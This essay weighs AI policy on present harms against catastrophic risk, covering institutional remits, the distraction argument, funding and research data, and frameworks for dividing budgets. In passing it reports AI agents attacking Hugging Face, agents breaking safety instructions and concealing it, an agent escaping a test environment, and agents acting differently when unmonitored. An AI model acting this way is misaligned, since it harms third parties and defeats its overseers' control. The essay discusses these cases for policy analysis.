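The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the United Nations panel.

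The 2026 edition still covers present harms. Its eight sections on risks include scams and sexual images, cyberattacks, unreliable output, effects on jobs, and loss of human autonomy, and AI already causes harm in several of these areas. The four subjects it dropped are no less real, but they are less closely tied to the newest systems, since even a simple hiring program can discriminate.

Leaving a subject to another institution works only if that institution is ready to cover it. Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, the same month that the UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel released a preliminary report in July, and United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive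 one in 2027. For about five months, neither body had a current assessment of bias or privacy. The UN panel now covers both, but it lacks the support of the US government, which has the most influence over American AI companies.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains covered by the panel, including security, environmental implications, human rights, democracy and child safety. Copyright has no domain of its own. Despite this breadth, the panel devoted its first thematic brief, in September 2026, to loss of control.

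That choice is weak evidence that catastrophic risks crowd out everything else, even in a body with a broad remit. The brief was about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which had happened two months earlier, and a scientific panel that ignored it would have been failing at its job. The panel had also covered the other subjects in its July report. The criticism will be much stronger if the next several briefs are all about loss of control.

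Britain's AI Safety Institute changed more abruptly. According to Meyer (2025), it had worked mainly on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and partly on misinformation and bias. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

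The same announcement added other present harms by creating a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government also kept future dangers in scope. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it said that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that it must not ignore this.

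So the institute kept documented harms that are crimes and dropped one that is mainly a matter of fairness. It separated security from other concerns, and the choice had little to do with when a harm occurs or how good the evidence is. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained that the new name better reflected the focus on serious risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). This does not explain why discrimination by a widely used system is less serious than a fraud. The government did not say whether politics played a part, though pairing bias with freedom of speech suggests that it wanted to avoid a controversial subject.

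Several organisations objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was alarmed by the change (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The fact-checking charity Full Fact accused the government of downgrading its safety and ethics standards, UKTN (2025) reported. The AI Now Institute (2025) was worried instead about the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, warning that the most advanced AI models have security weaknesses that could endanger national security if the military relies on them.

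Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute lost little in practice, because it had never done much on bias. But it had then also delivered less than people could expect from its earlier, broader description, which is a fair complaint about mixed remits. People worried about bias may have thought somebody in government was working on it.

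The British institute and the international report both covered bias while their remits were broad and dropped it when their remits narrowed. This counts against the idea that present harms suffer from sharing an institution with catastrophic ones. The visible damage came from separating them, at least where nobody else took over the work at once. The British press release named no other body to take over the work on bias.

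Someone who believes the distraction claim could answer that the broad remit created the competition, and that bias lost out because the other harms sounded more frightening. This is possible, but testing it would require finding an institution that worked only on bias and checking whether it kept more of its budget over the same years. Two changes of scope, each with a different explanation, are too few to show which arrangement generally protects work on present harms.

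### One list with different kinds of evidence

The complaint that speculative harms gain credibility from being grouped with documented ones can be checked against actual lists. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, puts disinformation, crime, mental health, loss of control and environmental impact in five bullet points of similar length. Only the verbs indicate that the evidence differs. Criminals "are using" AI for fraud, while experts warn that AI "could become" harder to govern. Someone skimming the list can easily miss this difference and assume that all five dangers are equally well established.

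According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel's September brief separates what the Hugging Face incident shows from what more capable agents might do later. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a reason to expect that people will stay in control. Its immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity has been neglected and safeguards lag behind capabilities. It worries more that today's training can give agents their own goals, and that agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

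Yet the press release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a far broader claim than one incident could establish. Many people will read only the press release, so separating evidence from projection in a scientific document does little good if the summary mixes them.

None of this shows that mixed lists mislead readers. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made such harm seem more possible, but nobody in their experiments read a list that combined present and catastrophic harms. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving some people a plain list and others the same list with a grade for the evidence behind each item, then asking both groups how well supported each harm is. If the grades made no difference to the answers, mixing the two kinds of harm would be a more serious problem than it now appears.

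A mixed list might also make its documented harms less credible. Someone who finds the risk of human extinction absurd may conclude that whoever wrote the list tends to exaggerate, and then take its warning about fraud less seriously. This is as plausible as the opposite effect, and equally untested.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to assess the argument. They reconstructed it from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts, because critics had seldom set it out in full. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

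- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

A further premise is that if discussing existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussing existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

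*Hype and investment.* Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, almost eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it would have increased both investment and worry. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms.

This is a good answer to anyone who blames the 2023 boom on that year's warnings, but a weaker one to Marcus, whose complaint covers a decade and includes the help that people worried about extinction gave to OpenAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT cannot explain those companies' early growth, which came before its release. Marcus doesn't estimate how much smaller the industry would have been without the warnings, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

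Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in warning that AI could cause extinction, but point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives in other industries influenced policy greatly without talking about extinction, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues also think that warnings of catastrophe strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

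Recent events in California support them on that last point. An industry coalition called the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent theoretical, and OpenAI opposed SB 53 until its own agents attacked another company. Companies that wanted to use the fear of catastrophe to avoid regulation would be unlikely to dismiss it when a bill depended on it. They could still use it in other ways, such as presenting themselves as the only ones competent to handle a dangerous technology, which is closer to Ball's complaint.

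Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of all risks.

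These two examples are weak evidence. A company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still tell legislators to worry about something else. A better test would count how often companies raise each kind of harm in private meetings, consultation responses and public speeches, and compare the results. Swoboda and colleagues concede that such framing could cause some distraction if it concerned only systems that do not exist and played down present harms.

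Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians had not abandoned present problems. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers.

That was true when they wrote, but catastrophic risk has since moved up the political agenda. California has enacted SB 53, and Sanders and Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Yet Sanders's earlier bill to halt data centres was partly about workers and household electricity bills. His concern about extinction did not stop him from trying to address present harms, though his example doesn't show whether Congress as a whole has time for both.

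Swoboda and colleagues question whether these effects amount to distraction. They argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that concern about existential risk may draw people into thinking about other risks. They cite search trends and continued funding for organisations that work on present harms. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might prioritise cleaning a model's training data, while someone worried about loss of control might consider that useless against the danger they think matters most.

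They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction may occur. That seems right about the argument they examined, but their version is easier to refute than it needs to be. Its final premise applies only if discussion of existential risk has all four effects, so disproving one effect defeats the argument. A critic could reasonably hold that any one of these effects would cause distraction.

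The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest way distraction can happen: talented researchers or charitable donors choose one subject over another, without anyone misleading the public or writing a bad law. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute therefore has an interest in the conclusion, though this does not make the reasoning wrong.

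### Funding, papers and researchers

Data on funding are poor. Marcus estimates that people worried about extinction have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars", but doesn't say how he arrived at the figure. For work on present harms, most of the available figures are for individual grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000 over the same period. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work of this kind.

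These grants show that some leading critics of AI companies did not lose support in the year when the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. They don't show what happened to smaller organisations, and foundations often take more than a few months to change direction. Subtracting $200 million from a billion doesn't give the funding gap either, because the first figure is a set of pledges with no timetable and the second is a guess about a decade.

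Even a billion dollars would be only about 4% of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. Money for work on either present or catastrophic harms could therefore come from the industry's profits or general taxation, without reducing funding for the other. But for a foundation with a fixed AI budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other.

Figures on publications are better. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keyword lists and then a language model to pick out work on AI safety or AI ethics. "Safety" here includes making systems robust and keeping them under control, and "ethics" includes fairness, accountability and transparency.

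| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The two fields have almost equal numbers of papers, so work on catastrophic risk has not displaced work on present harms at these conferences. The balance may be different elsewhere, because the sample included two ethics conferences and excluded papers published only online, as much safety research is. Many of the "safety" papers are also probably about the reliability of today's systems, not extinction. Together, the two fields made up only 6% of the papers searched, so either could grow without taking researchers from the other.

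Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The total is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total. If the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record, the three percentages are exactly consistent.

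Authors with a mixed record were 51% of those with at least two papers, so the headline figure of 83.1% appears to describe only the specialists. About 17% of specialists' collaborations crossed the divide, compared with roughly half if they had chosen partners without regard to field. The division is real, but a large group of researchers works on both sides of it. Some of them may count as mixed only because one paper used a keyword from the other list.

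The links between the fields also depend on relatively few people. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 89.7%. They suggest that the distraction argument is one of the tensions keeping the fields apart. Researchers who see each other as rivals for money have less reason to work together, though the data cannot show whether this happened.

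Co-authorship doesn't show whether the two groups read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations because people cite papers for many reasons, including to attack them, and a citation goes in only one direction. But two fields could share few authors and still use each other's methods. A citation study that tried to separate approval from criticism would help show whether the division wastes effort.

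No study yet appears to show that work on catastrophic risk has displaced work on present harms, or the reverse. Counting papers or grants each year would not be enough to show this. If a country's spending on present harms rose from $8 million to $12 million over five years while its spending on catastrophic harms rose from $2 million to $18 million, the share for present harms would halve from 80% to 40%, even though their funding had risen by half.

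Whether this is displacement depends on what would have happened otherwise. If alarm about catastrophe brought in all the new money, it increased funding for work on present harms by $4 million. If the government would have spent the full $30 million anyway and kept the original shares, that work lost $12 million. The recorded spending is the same in both cases.

Funders are in the best position to find out whether support for work on catastrophic risk takes money and researchers from work on present harms, because they know which applications they rejected. A foundation that opened a programme on catastrophic risk could compare its acceptance rate for proposals on bias before and after, and check whether the programme used new money or drew on the existing budget. It could also ask the researchers it now supports what they would have worked on without the grant, since research on discrimination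 loses only those who would otherwise have done it, not those who would have built faster chatbots.

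## Dividing effort when no single ranking is agreed

A foundation would still have to set next year's budget even if it knew whether its work on catastrophic risk took money from work on present harms. Its trustees may disagree about how likely loss of control is, whether future generations count, or how much evidence a grant needs, and research is unlikely to settle all of these questions in time. They can divide the money without agreeing on a ranking, by giving each view its own share, choosing measures that work tolerably well whoever is right, or looking for measures that everyone supports for different reasons.

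### Splitting the budget between outlooks

Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives each outlook a share. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Two worldviews may differ about facts, about morality or about how to handle uncertainty. *Worldview diversification* means putting substantial resources behind each one that the funder finds highly plausible. For AI harms, it could work like this:

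1. List the outlooks that well-informed people still hold after hearing the arguments against them.
2. Give each outlook a share of the budget, with more for those that seem more credible.
3. Let each outlook spend its share by its own standard. One team might count fraud victims helped within two years, while another estimates reductions in the risk of extinction.
4. Stop adding money to an outlook once further grants achieve much less, and review the shares as opinions change.

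The main argument for splitting is that the best grants run out. Karnofsky guessed that, at his organisation's scale, giving ten times as much to a cause such as AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among ten outlooks. The first $10 million spent on the best outlook does 5 units of good, and the first $10 million spent on each of the others does 1 unit. Spreading the money evenly does 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best outlook does 10 if ten times the money does twice the good.

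With these numbers, splitting stops being the better choice once the best outlook is more than nine times as good as the rest. Someone who counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives thinks the programme against extinction in the worked example does 400,000 times as much good as the one against a smaller disaster, so diminishing returns give them no reason to fund anything else.

Karnofsky's second argument doesn't require a common unit of good. People with different values, before knowing which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever gets the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. If a tenth of the money would do half the good that all of it would do for a cause, a rich person who spends a tenth on their own cause and the rest on the others' loses only half of what they could have achieved by their own standard, and everyone else gains a great deal. This is a good reason for a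 very large funder to share, but it doesn't determine how much each cause should get.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving mostly sets each worldview's share of resources by how credible it seems, and accepts that this will not maximise its impact by any single standard.

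Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). In July 2026 it also raised that year's commitment to the health programmes GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It calls this a one-off surge, made mainly because it expects more money from donors in future. Its outlook on AI also affects its health spending. It thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, which is a reason to spend the health money sooner.

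None of the four worldviews is specifically about present harms from AI, so a fraud programme would probably have to compete for money with vaccines and malaria nets. Coefficient Giving now expects its health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $100. If saving a life means 50 more healthy years, that is $5,000 per life. The invented programme against Harm A costs $450,000 per life saved, 90 times as much. Splitting the budget therefore protects funding for work on a present harm only if that harm has its own share, or if the work does well by the standard of a broader share.

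### Whether the shares are arbitrary

Coefficient Giving says it has no "precise formula" for balancing worldviews. If each worldview got an equal share, the split would depend on how people count worldviews. For example, "present harms" and "catastrophic harms" would each get half, but dividing the second into pandemics and loss of control would raise its total share to two-thirds. Weighting by credence avoids this, because splitting a worldview also splits its credence. But trustees who disagree about the risk will probably also disagree about the credences.

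Fixed shares can also waste money, as Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose two teams get the same budget every year, and their last $1 million would achieve the following.

| | Fraud victims helped | Reduction in catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 1 unit |
| Year 2 | 40 | 3 units |

If the catastrophe team lends the fraud team $1 million in the first year and gets it back in the second, the fraud team helps 60 more victims over the two years, and the catastrophe team reduces risk by 2 more units. Both do better by their own standards, so a funder who refuses to allow the loan wastes some of the money.

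Loans of this kind can solve the problem, but Sempere considers them a hack. If the teams negotiate a general exchange rate between their causes, it will depend on irrelevant things such as who bargains harder. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of projects directly, then move money until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good. That would be better if anyone could do it well, but he concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. The loan in the example requires much less information, since each team only has to compare its own opportunities in the two years.

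Small donors have little reason to split their giving between causes. Karnofsky doesn't recommend it even for someone giving $100,000 a year, because they are unlikely to exhaust the good opportunities in one cause. He also doesn't recommend it for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Measures that do acceptably in many scenarios

If a government department has to choose one programme and people cannot agree on probabilities, it can use *robust decision-making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and try to fix the plan. They look for a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

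One rule for comparing the plans is to choose the one whose largest *regret* across the scenarios is smallest. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much less harm it prevents than the best available plan would have prevented there. In this invented example, the first three columns of numbers are units of harm prevented.

| Measure | AI progress slows | Criminal misuse grows | AI becomes hard to control | Largest regret |
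|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevention | 100 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Security at AI companies | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Research on controlling AI | 0 | 20 | 120 | 100 |

Fraud prevention has its largest regret if AI becomes hard to control, because in that case it prevents nothing, while research would prevent 120 units. Security has the smallest maximum regret, since it never falls more than 60 units short of the best choice.

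Ranking by expected value gives a different answer. A sceptic who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% expects 78 units from fraud prevention, 64 from security and 16 from research. A worried colleague who gives them 10%, 20% and 70% expects 18, 64 and 88. They disagree about the best measure, but both put security second. By their own estimates, the sceptic gives up 14 units by accepting security and the colleague gives up 24. The sceptic would give up 62 by accepting research, and the colleague would give up 70 by accepting fraud prevention.

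Security does well here partly because the possible losses in the three scenarios are similar in size. If the figures for the control scenario were ten times as large, research would be the least-regret option, whether the probability of that scenario was 70% or one in a million. When the scenarios include extinction, the least-regret rule can therefore ignore probability, as maximin does.

The result can also depend on a measure that nobody chooses. Suppose officials consider a fourth measure that prevents 190 units of harm if progress slows, prevents none if misuse grows, and adds 10 if AI becomes hard to control. Security's regret then rises to 130, which leaves fraud prevention with the least regret, at 120. It is odd that adding a losing option should move fraud prevention ahead of security.

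Setting a minimum for every scenario avoids both problems. If a measure must prevent at least 50 units in each scenario, only security qualifies in the original table, and it still qualifies after either change. Somebody has to choose the minimum and the scenarios, but people can often agree that a result is unacceptable without agreeing on how likely it is. The plan can also change as evidence arrives, for instance through if-then rules.

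### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can also support the same measure for different reasons. Legal scholars call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, Cass Sunstein's term. *Bridging the Gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applies the idea to AI policy and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one achievement of such agreements. Countries could agree on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

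Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggest four areas: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, measures against disinformation, and protection of citizens from hidden manipulation. For example, someone who worries about criminals exploiting vulnerable people and someone who worries about the open release of much more advanced systems can both support more care before research is published.

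Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement that skips the reasons may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which settles neither the theory nor what anyone has to do. They therefore want agreements on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Incident reporting, security and independent evaluation are other candidates, but each looks less straightforward once somebody writes the details.

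*Incident reporting.* Reports from hospitals, banks and employers could give better counts of observed harms than press articles do. The most useful reports on loss of control describe near misses inside a few AI companies, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. One law can require both kinds of report, but they need different thresholds. If companies report only injuries, the law misses most warnings about loss of control, as California's did in 2026. If every hospital and bank has to report every near miss, officials may receive thousands of transcription errors and overlook an escaped agent. Separate forms and staff would help. Deciding what to publish is harder, because victims benefit from knowing which product failed, but a detailed account of how an agent broke in could help criminals copy it.

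Security has the widest appeal. Checking that test computers are cut off from the internet protects other companies from break-ins now and gives a future system fewer ways to escape. Protecting a trained model's files makes it harder for a criminal to steal a copy and remove its safeguards. But security does nothing about a hiring program that discriminates while working as its owner intended. It can make such harms harder to find if a company uses it as a reason to keep outside researchers away. It also conflicts with releasing models openly, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

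*Independent evaluation.* An outside evaluator can test whether a hiring program treats groups differently, or whether an agent breaks its instructions when its inputs suggest it is unmonitored. Both sides can support a legal right of access for evaluators, but the two tests need different access. A test for discrimination works best with records from real employers after release, while a test for dangerous behaviour may require an unreleased model and a look at its internal workings. A rejected applicant would want the discrimination test published in full, whereas evaluators of dangerous behaviour have a reason to keep some tests secret, since a later model could learn to recognise them from its training data. Evaluators also have limited time, so agreeing on "independent evaluation" may only postpone the argument about which harm to test for first.

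These conflicts mostly concern details that legislators can write separately for each kind of harm. All three measures are therefore good candidates for agreement, though their budgets still need dividing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests that limited money is a reason for a coordinated approach, because coordination reduces inefficient specialisation. This argument is persuasive for a shared reporting office or a shared right of access, but less so for the evaluators, because an expert in employment discrimination can't easily become an expert in AI agents.

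### Whether present harms lead to catastrophic ones

If present harms make catastrophe more likely, people who disagree about priorities have another reason to cooperate. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe how this could happen without AI more advanced than today's. They use the idea of an *existential risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

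One diagram has arrows from existing AI, through its effects on society, to several sources of existential risk. Competition over AI, for example, could increase tension between nuclear powers and encourage developers to neglect safety. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Systems that choose what people see on social media could spread false information and make it harder for a country to respond to a pandemic or climate change.

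The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a more general account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms interact and weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, today's incident records might contain early signs of an existential catastrophe. But nobody knows where the point of collapse is, or whether societies repair this kind of damage faster than it builds up.

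The evidence for the pathway from social media to a failed pandemic response gets weaker at each step. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research showing that platforms which select content to hold people's attention favour posts that provoke anger, and point to waves of false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. Sahil Loomba and colleagues tested the next step in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. They randomly assigned people in Britain and the United States to see either false or accurate posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts reduced that intention by about six percentage points compared with the accurate ones.

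That is a worrying effect from a few posts, but the experiment measured only stated intentions immediately afterwards. The researchers also chose the posts, so it doesn't show how much AI recommendations contributed. There is no direct evidence for the last step, in which a worse pandemic response leads to an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 killed millions of people amid widespread false information but came nowhere near ending civilisation. A deadlier virus might do so, but that part of the pathway is still theory-based.

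Reducing a present harm may not be the best way to prevent a catastrophe, even if the harm does make the catastrophe more likely. Suppose false information spread by AI raises the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 1.1%, and $10 million would remove a twentieth of that increase, lowering the chance by 0.005 percentage points. If the same money spent on detecting outbreaks would remove a fiftieth of the whole risk, it would lower the chance by 0.022 points, more than four times as much. The two programmes would be equally good at preventing the pandemic only if false information accounted for 40% of the risk.

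The programme against false information would also help people during ordinary outbreaks, and might be the better choice once a funder counts those benefits. The funder should count the link to catastrophe as an additional benefit, in proportion to its probable size, and could reasonably use it to choose between two programmes that are otherwise about equally good.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that tension between states affects five of their six sources of risk, while AI's effect on relations between states and citizens matters only for permanent repression. They tentatively treat tension between states as more important for research, but call such comparisons "speculative at best". The diagram doesn't show how strong each link is, and one strong link could matter more than five weak ones.

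Some present harms may have no important link to catastrophe. Helping people whose classmates or former partners have made fake sexual images of them is worthwhile whether or not it makes extinction less likely. A funder who supports that work only to prevent extinction would probably drop it after carefully estimating its effect on that risk.
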